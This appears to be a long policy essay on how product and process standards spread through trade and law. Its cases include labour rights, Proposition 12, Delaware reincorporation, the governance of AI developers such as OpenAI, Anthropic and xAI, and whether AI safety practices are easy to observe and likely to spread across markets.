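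But market pressure doesn't seem to have caused the tightening. Neither a country's openness to trade nor the foreign investment it received had a significant effect on how often it tightened its limits. EU membership did for product standards, and joining international environmental agreements did for process standards. Holzinger and Sommerer suggest that governments and firms who feared being undercut sought a common rule, which works like a cartel whose members cannot cheat. By the end of the period studied, all six product standards had become EU law, but only three of the eight process standards had. A process standard can become stricter this way only if an institution has the power to bind the competitors.

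### Labour rights followed trade, mostly on paper

Greenhill and colleagues asked whether developing countries that sell to places with strong labour rights improve their own. They studied 90 countries from 1986 to 2002, using scores built from reports by the US State Department, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and a world confederation of unions. The scores cover 37 kinds of violation, split into two scales. A legal ban on collective bargaining lowers a country's score for laws, while the murder of a union organiser lowers its score for practices. For each country they then worked out the average score of its customers:

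*trade context = the sum, over all export markets, of (that market's labour score × its share of the country's exports).*

A country that sends 60% of its exports to a market scoring 25 and the other 40% to one scoring 15 has a trade context of 21. In 2002 Egypt scored 12.5 for its laws while its export markets averaged 23.1, so the theory would predict upward pressure on Egyptian law.

When the trade context for laws was one point higher, a country's own laws scored about 0.2 points higher a year later and 0.3 points higher after three years. This is a sizeable effect on a scale where countries typically differ by about 2.3 points. How much a country traded overall made no significant difference. For practices, the effect was less than half as large and statistically significant only after three years. It disappeared once the model controlled for cultural ties between countries or for events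 that affected all of them in the same year, whereas the effect for laws held in both cases.

The correlation might arise simply because countries with strong labour rights choose to buy from countries that already respect them. To test this, the study replaced actual exports with the amounts predicted from distance, income, shared language and similar factors, and the results barely changed. A harder problem is that the same correlation would appear if lax customers were lowering their suppliers' standards. The article argues, plausibly but without measuring it, that governments seldom rewrite labour laws to please a lax customer and would more likely stop enforcing them. Average standards in the sample also fell slightly over the period, so trade may have slowed a decline without reversing it.

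The gap between laws and practices fits the theory better than it first appears to. A campaigner in Washington can read a process rule in a statute without entering a factory, just as a buyer can inspect a product without seeing how it was made. A government under pressure can pass such a statute with little effort and without changing what factories do.

Cambodia made more progress by adding inspectors. From 1999 to 2004 the United States let it export more clothing in return for a guarantee that it would enforce its own labour law, and ILO monitors helped check the factories. Textiles and clothing earned 80% of the country's export income, so factory owners had strong reasons to cooperate. Studies cited by Greenhill and colleagues found that compliance was imperfect but respect for workers' rights was high.

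### Certificates for what buyers cannot see

Buyers can also ask for a certificate. ISO 14001, the most widely adopted voluntary environmental standard, requires a company to set up a system for managing its effects on the environment, which an outside auditor then checks. The standard sets no limit on emissions. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged firms to adopt the standard if their country's main export markets had already adopted it. Liston-Heyes and Heyes, in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, pooled 20 years of published studies and found that journals had favoured positive results, but that exporting still had a real effect on adoption after they corrected for this.

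The effect seems to depend on buyers distrusting the exporter's government, since a foreign buyer who trusts the local inspectors has less need of a certificate. *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (2013), which covers 129 countries from 1997 to 2009, finds that pressure from foreign customers and investors led firms to seek certificates only where domestic regulation was poor.

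In a study of nearly 3,700 American facilities, Potoski and Prakash found that certification improved compliance with environmental law. Their later cross-country study, *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014), found that the standard's effect on pollution depended on how strict domestic regulation was. Who pays the auditor also matters. Research on Rugmark, a label for carpets made without child labour, found little effect on working conditions. The carpet firms hired and paid their own monitors, which gave them a reason to pick the most lenient.

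### California's pork law

In 2018, 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12. According to Justia's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the law forbids selling whole pork in California from a breeding pig, or her immediate offspring, if she was kept where she could not lie down, stand up, stretch her limbs or turn around freely. The ban applies wherever the farm is. The National Pork Producers Council, the main industry lobby, estimates in *California Proposition 12* (2025) that California eats 12% to 15% of the country's pork but produces less than 1% of the supply. Nearly all the farms concerned are therefore in other states.

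California can't tell from a pork chop how the sow was housed, and it has no authority to send inspectors to Iowa. Swire raised the same difficulty about a smokestack in Nevada. California got around it by requiring proof of compliance before pork can be sold in the state. Farmers who want to sell there let certifiers onto their farms, and records accompany the meat to the shop. A farmer who refuses breaks no law and loses only the California market.

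The Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation challenged the law under the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against trade between states or burdening it too heavily. Courts have inferred the doctrine from Congress's constitutional power over that trade. The producers did not allege discrimination, since California's own farmers must follow the same rule. They argued that a state may not in effect control how people farm elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in May 2023. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Constitution addresses many weighty issues, but "the type of pork chops California merchants may sell is not on that list", as The Washington Times (2023) reported. Even Chief Justice John Roberts, who dissented in part, agreed that effects outside a state's borders do not generally invalidate its law.

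The justices were much more closely divided on a second claim, which relied on a 1970 case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*. Under *Pike*, judges may strike down a state law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. SCOTUSblog's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* records a 5–4 vote to dismiss the claim, though the five justices in the majority had different reasons. Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought that judges cannot weigh a farmer's costs against a voter's moral objection to cruelty. Gorsuch and Thomas also thought, along with Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, that the producers had not shown a substantial burden. The ABA Journal explains that the four dissenters would have let the producers pursue the claim.

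The ruling therefore lets a state attach process conditions to a sale if it treats its own producers the same way. Howe (2023), in *Court upholds California animal-welfare law*, reports Justice Brett Kavanaugh's warning that the law could serve as a blueprint for other states to impose their policies on matters from immigration to abortion. A state could presumably do the same for AI by allowing sales only of models whose developers had run certain tests. A developer could still bring a *Pike* claim, because six of the nine justices preserved that test, and the developer might have better evidence of a heavy burden than the pig farmers did.

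### What the law did to pig farming

Proposition 12 changed how some farmers keep their sows, but not the industry's general practice. The National Pork Producers Council estimates that compliant housing costs some farms 25% to 40% more per sow. The industry supplies California separately because converting every barn in the country would cost far more. Compliant pork has averaged only about 5% of reported wholesale volume and sells at a wholesale premium of roughly 24 cents a pound. Faunalytics' *Are Welfare Laws Reshaping U.S. Animal Product Production And Trade?* reports that 27% of US producers have invested in compliance or are working toward it.

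The premium gives farmers a reason to convert. *'If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market'* (Moynihan, 2026) reports that Joe Maxwell, a hog farmer and former lieutenant governor of Missouri, gets about 5% more for hogs he sells in California than elsewhere. The US Department of Agriculture has a reporting category for such payments. The Penn State Center for Agricultural and Shale Law quotes its legal definition, which covers any increase in the base price for reasons other than the characteristics of the carcass. So a process that nobody can detect in the meat can earn a premium once someone certifies it.

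Shoppers and small farms bore some of the cost. The National Pork Producers Council, which fought the law, cites government data showing that California's pork prices are still more than 20% higher than before it took effect. The council also says that 12% of small pork operations left the market or moved away from breeding in early 2025 because of costs and uncertainty. Faunalytics, which researches animal advocacy, notes that critics have questioned one prominent price analysis because it uses private retail data. It also reports that California's share of the nation's fresh pork fell from 8.8% to 7.5%, which suggests that sellers and shoppers adjusted partly by selling and buying less pork there.

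Farmers who converted now defend the rule, much like the German carmakers of the 1980s. Brad Clemens, whose company is among the ten largest pork producers, told the Center for a Humane Economy that a federal override would undermine years of preparation (*Large and Small Producers Swing Behind Prop 12*). The House passed the override, known as the Save Our Bacon Act, as part of its farm bill in April 2026. On 6 December, Humane World Action Fund, which campaigned against the override, cited media reports that negotiators had left it out of the package going to a vote (*Major victory for farmed animals*, 2026). The group counts this as the override's fifth defeat since 2008. Support from converted producers probably helped defeat it, but Congress could try again.

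### Sorting AI safety practices

Six common practices of frontier developers divide along the same line.

| Practice | Type | What a regulator or buyer can observe | What inspection would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | Product | The model's answers to test questions | Ordinary access, with new tests after each update |
| Labelling AI-made content | Product | Visible labels, and hidden marks if a detector exists | Samples of output and a working detector |
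| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Process | The results that the developer publishes | The model with its refusals removed, the test records and time before release |
| Securing model weights | Process | Certificates, and thefts that become public | Site visits, access logs and trial break-ins |
| Limiting internal use | Process | Almost nothing | Usage logs, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers |
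| Reporting incidents | Process | The reports themselves, and incidents that leak | Internal records that would reveal unreported incidents |

Checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests is the closest AI equivalent to a tailpipe test. A regulator can open an account, ask the model a thousand dangerous questions and count how many it answers. The result is less dependable than an exhaust reading because a user may later find a phrasing that gets around the refusal, and the developer may change the model the following week. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), users can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Labels on AI-generated content are also easy to check, but a screenshot may remove a mark stored in the file.

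Outsiders can only partly check a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They can read the results but can't tell how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's full ability, so a reassuring result may only reflect a careless test. An inspector could repeat the test but would need a version of the model without refusals, because a released model that refuses the questions would reveal little.

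Security and internal use are even harder to observe. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and the developer may not notice the theft. Business customers often ask software suppliers for security certificates, but mainly to protect their own data, so they have less reason to ask whether the developer could stop a foreign intelligence service from taking the weights. When only the developer's own staff use a new model, there is no customer to ask about its safety and no sale to block.

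A company that reports no incidents may have had none, may have missed them or may have hidden them. Customers may also penalise honest reporting, since a developer that reports ten incidents looks more dangerous than a rival that had twenty and reported two.

Some AI safety practices are harder to confine to one market than pig farming practices are. A farmer can keep separate barns for different markets, but a developer that serves the same model everywhere cannot guard its weights for Europe alone. The results of a test for weapons knowledge also apply in every country where the developer sells the model. Refusals and labels are easier to confine, because a developer can add a filter or a label only for users in one country. So the practices that outsiders can check most easily are also among the easiest to confine to one market, while those that are hardest to check would protect people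 everywhere if the developer carried them out.

### The AI Act as product-safety law

The EU modelled its AI Act on its product-safety laws, and Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that this approach suits some of the Act's aims poorly. The EU chose it partly because it can legislate only where its member states have given it authority, and the aim of protecting fundamental rights does not by itself give it that authority. Lawmakers therefore relied on their power to harmonise the single market. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must make sure the system meets technical requirements before selling it, usually by checking its own work, and must then monitor it for problems once it is in use.

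Product-safety law measures risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. This works for a toaster but less well for a hiring tool that wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in a hundred, at a cost of perhaps €2,000 each. The expected harm is only €20 per qualified applicant, but if most employers in a city buy the same tool, it may shut the same people out of one job after another. Almada and Radu point out that the formula can miss such cumulative harms, as well as rights violations that can't be quantified. They also object that the Act's requirements are abstract, which leaves companies and private standards bodies to decide what a right means in software.

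These criticisms are convincing for discrimination and similar harms, but less so for engineered pathogens or cyberattacks, which threaten health and safety, the traditional concerns of product law. Even there, the formula requires an estimate of likelihood, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes on which to base one. The draft Act also classed systems by their intended purpose, which did not suit general-purpose models because they have no single purpose. Lawmakers responded by adding separate duties for these models. One of them, the duty to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", is a process standard inside a product law.

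The Act's reach still depends largely on the European market. Almada notes that it covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it, but a model used only for research in a developer's American offices would be hard to bring under the Act. If other governments copy the Act, they will copy these gaps too. Some may find it hard to copy at all because, as Almada observes, many countries may lack the expertise to apply its rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

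### Which practices markets can carry

Refusing to help with biological weapons is the rule most likely to spread through the market. Outsiders can test for it, and almost no paying customer loses anything by it, so a developer loses little by applying it everywhere. Refusals on contested subjects such as political speech are more likely to differ by country, because users elsewhere would object to them. Hidden marks in AI-made images could also spread worldwide, since they barely affect users. Visible labels probably won't spread unless several large markets require them.

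Market pressure will probably spread documents about capability tests and weight security faster than it spreads the practices themselves, as it did with labour law. A large buyer can insist on a published safety framework or a certificate, and a developer that has produced one for Europe has little reason to withhold it elsewhere. Checking whether the tests were thorough and the weights are secure requires inspectors with access to the model and the premises, preferably not ones whom the developer chooses and pays.

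Incident reporting and limits on internal use need legal duties from the start. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both contain some reporting duties, but a duty to report works only if someone can find out what a company left out. The government where the developer has its offices can best do that because it can demand records and protect employees who come forward. A foreign government with a large market could follow California's approach to pork and refuse to admit a model unless its developer accepts inspection. The developer would then weigh the burden of inspection against its profit in that market.

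## Delaware company law and the law that governs AI developers

A company can change which state's law governs its directors' duties by reincorporating in another state, without moving its offices, factories or customers. A pig farmer, by contrast, can avoid California's housing rule only by giving up the California market. The company has this choice because of the internal affairs doctrine, under which US courts generally apply the law of the state that issued a company's charter to disputes among its directors, officers and shareholders, wherever it does business. The usual reason for the doctrine, which the Supreme Court gave in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), is that several states could otherwise make conflicting demands on the same board.

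Founders obtain a Delaware charter by filing a certificate, naming an agent in the state to receive legal papers and paying an annual tax. For an existing public company to move its charter to another state, its board must normally propose the move and its shareholders must approve it. ExxonMobil exchanged its New Jersey charter for a Texas one in July 2026, decades after moving its headquarters there. The Delaware effect is the tendency of firms to choose the jurisdiction whose law suits them best. Scholars have argued for fifty years about whether it makes company law better or worse.

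### What Delaware earns from charters

Delaware has about a million residents and, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*, 2.29 million business entities. Over two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, are incorporated there. The division collected $2.05 billion in fiscal year 2025, or roughly $2,000 per resident. That was about 31% of the state's general revenue, which DEFAC (2026), the council that forecasts the state's finances, put at $6.69 billion. Spotlight Delaware (2026) notes that people have long cited this money as the reason the state can do without a sales tax.

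Most of the money, $1.32 billion, came from the corporate franchise tax, an annual charge on corporations with a Delaware charter, according to DEFAC's *Background Detail for the Preparation of the June 2026 General Fund Revenue* (2026). In return, companies get the Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide business disputes without a jury, and a large body of past decisions that helps lawyers predict how a case will end.

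The tax matters mainly to small companies, because Delaware charges even the largest no more than $250,000 a year. *The race for corporate America* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Sonoma Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Colorado, pays Delaware $200,000 a year and would pay Nevada $650. For a company worth $100 billion, the saving would be too small to influence where it incorporates.

### Fifty years of argument

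William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, started the modern debate. In *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) he accused Delaware of leading a race to the bottom. He argued that because the state wanted revenue from chartering companies, and managers chose where to incorporate, its legislature and judges had loosened the duties that managers owed to shareholders. Cary wanted Congress to set minimum standards for large companies in every state.

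Winter (1977) replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* that Cary had overlooked investors. If Delaware law let managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would then raise money on worse terms than their rivals, and their low share prices would attract takeovers in which managers could lose their jobs. Managers would therefore look for law that served shareholders, and states that wanted charters would have to offer it.

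Romano (1985) found in *Law as a Product* that companies usually changed their state of incorporation shortly before a big step, such as selling shares to the public or making a series of acquisitions, and that most of them chose Delaware. Share prices tended to rise around the time of the move, which would be surprising if Delaware law harmed shareholders, although investors may have been reacting to the planned acquisitions. Romano also explained why companies trusted Delaware to keep its law up to date. Delaware depends so heavily on income from charters that it would lose a great deal if it let the law decay, and its constitution requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers to change the company statute.

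Lucian Bebchuk argued in *Federalism and the Corporation* (1992) that the effect of competition between states depends on the rule. Competition improves courts, because managers and shareholders both want them to be quick and competent. But it works badly for rules that can shift money or power from shareholders to managers, such as those on takeover defences or on deals between a company and the person who controls it.

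Suppose a founder owns 20% of a $50 billion company, and a laxer law would let him take an extra $100 million out of it. His shares lose $20 million, so he ends up $80 million better off at the other shareholders' expense. The company loses only 0.2% of its value, too little to attract a takeover or noticeably raise the cost of capital. The other shareholders can vote on reincorporating under the laxer law, but the board decides whether to propose it and can combine the laxer rule with changes those shareholders like.

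Kahan and Kamar's *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002) found that hardly any state other than Delaware was making a real effort to attract public companies. Most states would have earned little from chartering another company, and none had built a court to rival Delaware's Court of Chancery in order to attract companies.

In *Delaware's Competition* (2003), Mark Roe argued that Delaware's main rival was the federal government. Congress can take over any part of company law and has often done so. It regulated takeover bids in 1968, and in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, it set rules for audit committees and banned most company loans to executives. Delaware's lawmakers know that another scandal could lead Congress to take over more of company law, which gives them a reason not to favour managers too much. If Roe is right, we cannot tell from Delaware's record where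 competition between states would lead without federal pressure.

### Does a Delaware charter make a company more valuable?

Robert Daines tried to settle the argument by measuring what investors pay. *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) covered more than 4,000 listed companies between 1981 and 1996 and used a common yardstick:

*Tobin's Q = the market value of a company ÷ the cost of replacing its assets.*

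A company with $100 million of assets and a Q of 1.5 is worth $150 million. After allowing for size, industry, profitability and several other differences, Daines found that Delaware companies were worth roughly 2% to 5% more than companies elsewhere, or $3 million to $7.5 million in this example. Delaware companies were also more likely to receive takeover bids, which could explain part of their higher value because bidders usually pay more than the market price.

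In *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004), Guhan Subramanian extended the data to 2002 and separated companies by size. Small Delaware companies were worth more than small companies elsewhere from 1991 to 1996, but not afterwards. Larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by size, had no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002. His results differ from Daines's partly because Daines's average weighted small and large companies equally, and partly because Daines's data ended just before the premium disappeared.

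Neither study can fully separate the effect of the law from the kind of company that chooses it. Founders with good advisers may be more likely both to pick Delaware and to build valuable companies. Cary's account suggests that Delaware companies should be worth less, but neither study found this. A premium confined to small companies for a few years also gives little support to the view that competition had produced clearly better law.

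### Departures and Delaware's response

The recent departures from Delaware began with a dispute over pay. In January 2024 the state's Court of Chancery cancelled a $56 billion package that Tesla had awarded its chief executive, Elon Musk. According to Fortune (2024), Musk had already moved X, formerly Twitter, from Delaware to Nevada, and he then vowed to move Tesla to Texas. Tesla's shareholders approved the move in June.

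Many other companies were more worried about the *Match Group* decision of the same year. According to the law firm Klehr Harrison (2026), the decision expanded the use of the "entire fairness" test in deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Under this test, the defendants may have to prove that both the price and the process were fair, so a judge is less likely to dismiss a lawsuit early. After the decision, a controlling shareholder needed approval from both independent directors and the other shareholders to avoid the test.

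Delaware's legislature changed this with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) in March 2025. For most deals, either approval is now enough, and a controller needs both only when buying out the other shareholders. Another law firm, Skadden (2026), notes that if a deal meets these conditions, a court cannot undo it or make the directors or the controller pay damages. SB 21 also narrowed the range of internal records that shareholders can demand. Shareholders often use these records to build a case.

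Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, soon challenged the law in a suit over a $117 million asset purchase involving the company's controller. He argued that SB 21 unconstitutionally took power from the Court of Chancery and cancelled claims that shareholders already had. As Mondaq explains, the law also covered past deals unless someone had sued over them by 17 February 2025. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026, according to Reed Smith. The court had restored Musk's pay package two months earlier.

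Officials and businesses that supported SB 21 stressed Delaware's position as the leading corporate home and the need to protect its franchise revenue, according to Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the bill for the state. *Open for Business*, by the lawyers Bell, Kristy and colleagues, likewise describes the *Rutledge* and Tesla rulings as protecting the state's pro-business reputation.

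### What Texas and Nevada offer

Texas passed Senate Bill 29 in 2025. One of its main provisions, according to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026), concerns derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. Nevada has long advertised itself as friendly to managers, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is “DExit” real?* (2026) reports that the state has recently expanded its protections for directors and officers.

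| | Delaware after SB 21 | Texas | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protection for directors** | One independent approval protects most deals with a controller | The law presumes that directors of public companies acted properly | Directors generally pay damages only for fraud, intentional misconduct or knowingly breaking the law |
| **Who can bring a derivative suit** | A shareholder with any number of shares | A company may require a stake of up to 3% | A shareholder with any number of shares |
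| **Court** | Court of Chancery, founded in 1792 | Business Court, open since September 2024 | A pilot programme, with no permanent court yet |

The 3% threshold can rule out almost every shareholder. Dell was worth $258 billion when it moved to Texas in June 2026, so a 3% stake would have cost $7.7 billion. Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, has adopted the full 3%. Law professor Mohsen Manesh calculates in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that this was a stake of roughly $37 billion at the company's own valuation. SpaceX's bylaws also bar shareholder class actions and require the most important securities-fraud claims to be arbitrated individually. Courts have not yet decided whether all of this is lawful, but Manesh writes that SpaceX could not have attempted it with a Delaware charter.

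### How many companies have moved

The consultancy Analysis Group, in *DExit Trends*, counted 33 listed companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware between January 2024 and the start of July 2026, mostly for Texas or Nevada, and five that moved in. The departures equalled less than 1% of the 3,579 US-based listed companies of that size, in Delaware and elsewhere, at the end of June. Delaware's share of newly listed companies rose from 77% in 2025 to 87% in the first half of 2026.

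Delaware did much worse by value. SpaceX went public in June 2026 as a Texas company worth $1.77 trillion, which left Delaware with only 7% of the value of all new listings in the first half of the year. The nine largest companies to leave Delaware were worth about $1.16 trillion in total when they moved, and Tesla and Dell accounted for 72% of that.

Companies with a powerful founder are the most likely to leave Delaware. Six of the twelve that left in the first half of 2026 had one shareholder with more than a third of the votes. The law firm Foley & Lardner found that most companies proposing a move since January 2024 were technology firms that a founder led or controlled. But the practice may be spreading to other companies. A review of company votes published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026) found that 29% of the moves in the second half of 2025 involved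 a significant or controlling shareholder, down from 55% in the main voting season that spring. Among existing companies, 81% cited the legal environment as a reason and 50% cited Delaware's taxes and fees.

Some companies still prefer Delaware. TuHura Biosciences moved there from Nevada and told shareholders that courts had interpreted Delaware's law more extensively than Nevada's, according to Glass Lewis' *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025*.

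### Is this a race?

American company law now meets both of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions for a race, because some firms are moving to states whose law they prefer and states are changing their law to attract or keep them. Kahan and Kamar's finding is now dated, since Texas has built a court and rewritten its statute to attract companies. Texas is not doing this mainly for the fees; David Berger, a lawyer who advises boards, told Anderson that it also wants companies to move some of their operations there.

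Delaware passed SB 21 when few companies had left. Analysis Group found a net loss of only 11 large companies between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2025. Fear of more departures probably did more to produce the law than the departures themselves. Spotlight Delaware reports that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the state's chief corporate official, has since said the law helped ease companies' anxieties. Delaware has been less generous to entities that are unlikely to leave. It raised the annual tax on limited liability companies and partnerships from $300 to $400, according to the Caesar Rodney Institute, a Delaware think tank.

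The competition is making the law laxer for managers and controlling shareholders, in roughly the areas where Bebchuk expected problems. SB 21 deals largely with transactions between a company and its controller, and Texas has made it harder to sue directors. It is less certain that shareholders are worse off, because some lawsuits bring little benefit except fees for lawyers, and a board that fears being sued may turn down a good deal.

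Shareholder votes offer some evidence for Winter's view that investors notice the law, provided no founder can decide the result alone. *DExit* (2026) reports that by mid-June 2026, three widely held companies had asked their shareholders to approve a move to Texas, and two had succeeded. FirstCash, a pawnshop operator whose largest shareholder had 11% of the votes, won with 54%. Archer Aviation, an aircraft maker, got only 31% later in June. Investors seem to judge each proposal on its details, which supports Winter's view. But voting doesn't protect outside investors at a company like Dell, where the founder has 78% of the votes.

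Politics could still slow the trend. Texas elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, in November 2026. *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power*, a 2026 Newsday column, predicts that this will weaken the technology founders who want insiders to control companies, though the legislature would have to act to repeal SB 29. The federal government, which Roe sees as Delaware's rival, has recently supported the trend. In September 2025 the SEC stopped treating mandatory arbitration clauses as an obstacle to a public offering, which cleared the way for bylaws like SpaceX's.

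### Where AI developers have their charters

Of five leading US developers, only xAI is outside Delaware.

| Developer | State | Legal form | Who chooses most of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | The nonprofit |
| Anthropic | Delaware | Public benefit corporation | A trust whose members have no financial stake |
| Google, through its parent Alphabet | Delaware | Ordinary corporation | Its two founders, who together hold a majority of the votes |
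| Meta | Delaware | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes |
| xAI, through its parent SpaceX | Texas | Ordinary corporation | Elon Musk |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The duty is fairly weak in Delaware. Directors satisfy it by making an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved the decision. To sue over the balance at a listed company, shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the duty, even though they are meant to benefit from it.

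Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, has added other controls. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven founders will jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points to the "wiggle room" that the filing leaves the company.

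This arrangement will soon face a larger test. In November The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would become the most valuable public benefit corporation. Its new shareholders may want profits sooner than its directors do, but they will have few ways to make the directors agree.

### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's plan

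Because OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, two states later had a say in its restructuring. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The company first proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its business. After the two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, intervened, it agreed instead to a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit.

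Jennings decided in October 2025 not to object to the new plan, subject to conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which would let them weigh safety against profit.

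The nonprofit also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a member of that board. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes.

These powers are useful only if the people who hold them are willing to oppose the company. Within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit needed only two directors who did not also sit on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. When OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026, WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*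 reported that both states were still scrutinising its structure. California refused to release recent communications with the company, citing laws including those that protect investigative files.

Delaware had mixed motives in the negotiation. Its governor, Matt Meyer, celebrated the agreement, noting that OpenAI had called the state its corporate home for ten years (Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025). An ordinary company that disliked Jennings's terms could have asked its shareholders to approve a move to Nevada. A charity cannot so easily move its assets beyond the reach of the official who protects its beneficiaries, and reincorporating elsewhere would not have removed California's authority over OpenAI. OpenAI's nonprofit origins therefore gave both states more power over it than they have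 over most developers.

### xAI's changes of form and owner

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of the public benefit corporation. The Decoder reported at the time that Nevada law required an annual outside assessment of the company's effect on society and a published report. xAI dropped the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026, as Berg (2026) reported in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*.

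The merger of xAI and SpaceX, both controlled by Musk, is the kind of deal that made *Match Group* important in Delaware. The D&O Diary (2026), which covers directors' liability, suggests that passing key approvals through Nevada entities can reduce the risk of a lawsuit before a public offering. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that SpaceX, xAI's new owner, is a Texas corporation in which Musk can elect the whole board. In less than three years, xAI went from being a company legally required to report on its public benefit to being a division of a company with no such requirement.

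### What a charter cannot change

A company's choice of charter state affects what its directors owe to shareholders and who can sue them, but not the company's duties to people outside it. Exxon's refinery in Louisiana must meet the same pollution limits under a Texas charter as it did under a New Jersey one. Likewise, California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act cover developers that operate or sell in those places, wherever they are chartered. Moving headquarters or staff out of California would be a different and much more expensive decision.

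Company law can still affect safety indirectly. Delaware's courts let shareholders sue directors who made no real attempt to monitor a risk central to the business. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed such a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Boeing's directors settled a similar case for $237.5 million in 2021, after two 737 Max planes crashed. A shareholder in an AI developer could bring the same kind of claim if the board ignored warnings about a dangerous model.

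Such suits are hard to win and usually come after the damage. They also compensate the company, so harm to strangers counts only if it costs the company money. But they give directors a personal reason to ask about safety, including the security and internal testing that customers can't observe. A Texas company can remove most of that pressure by adopting a 3% threshold. Competition for charters can therefore weaken this safeguard, but not a safety law that applies to every developer selling in a state.

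If a legislature wrote AI safety duties into its company law, the duties could cover everything a developer did, anywhere in the world, but only while the developer kept its charter in that state. If most shareholders agreed, an ordinary company could escape them by filing papers in another state, without moving employees or losing customers.

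## Privacy law and the release of AI models in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, governs what companies do with the personal data of people in the EU. It covers foreign companies that offer them services, so an AI developer cannot escape it by moving its charter from Delaware to Texas. A developer that finds the law burdensome can comply everywhere, make a separate version of its model for Europe, or stay out of the European market. Its choice depends largely on how much it costs to make separate versions for different markets.

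### Two forecasts about the AI Act

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) forecast that parts of the draft AI Act would change products worldwide. They estimated that the EU accounted for 5% to 20% of global spending on AI, and expected most large companies to want to keep that business. They also thought that the industry's domination by a few multinationals made a single worldwide product more attractive.

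Much of their argument concerns "forking", the point in development where a compliant version must split from the ordinary one. A rule on training data forces an early fork, and the company may have to train a second model. When the company can comply by changing a setting, the fork comes late and two versions cost little more than one. Tesla, for example, responded to a European rule on driver assistance with a software update that limited Autopilot only in Europe.

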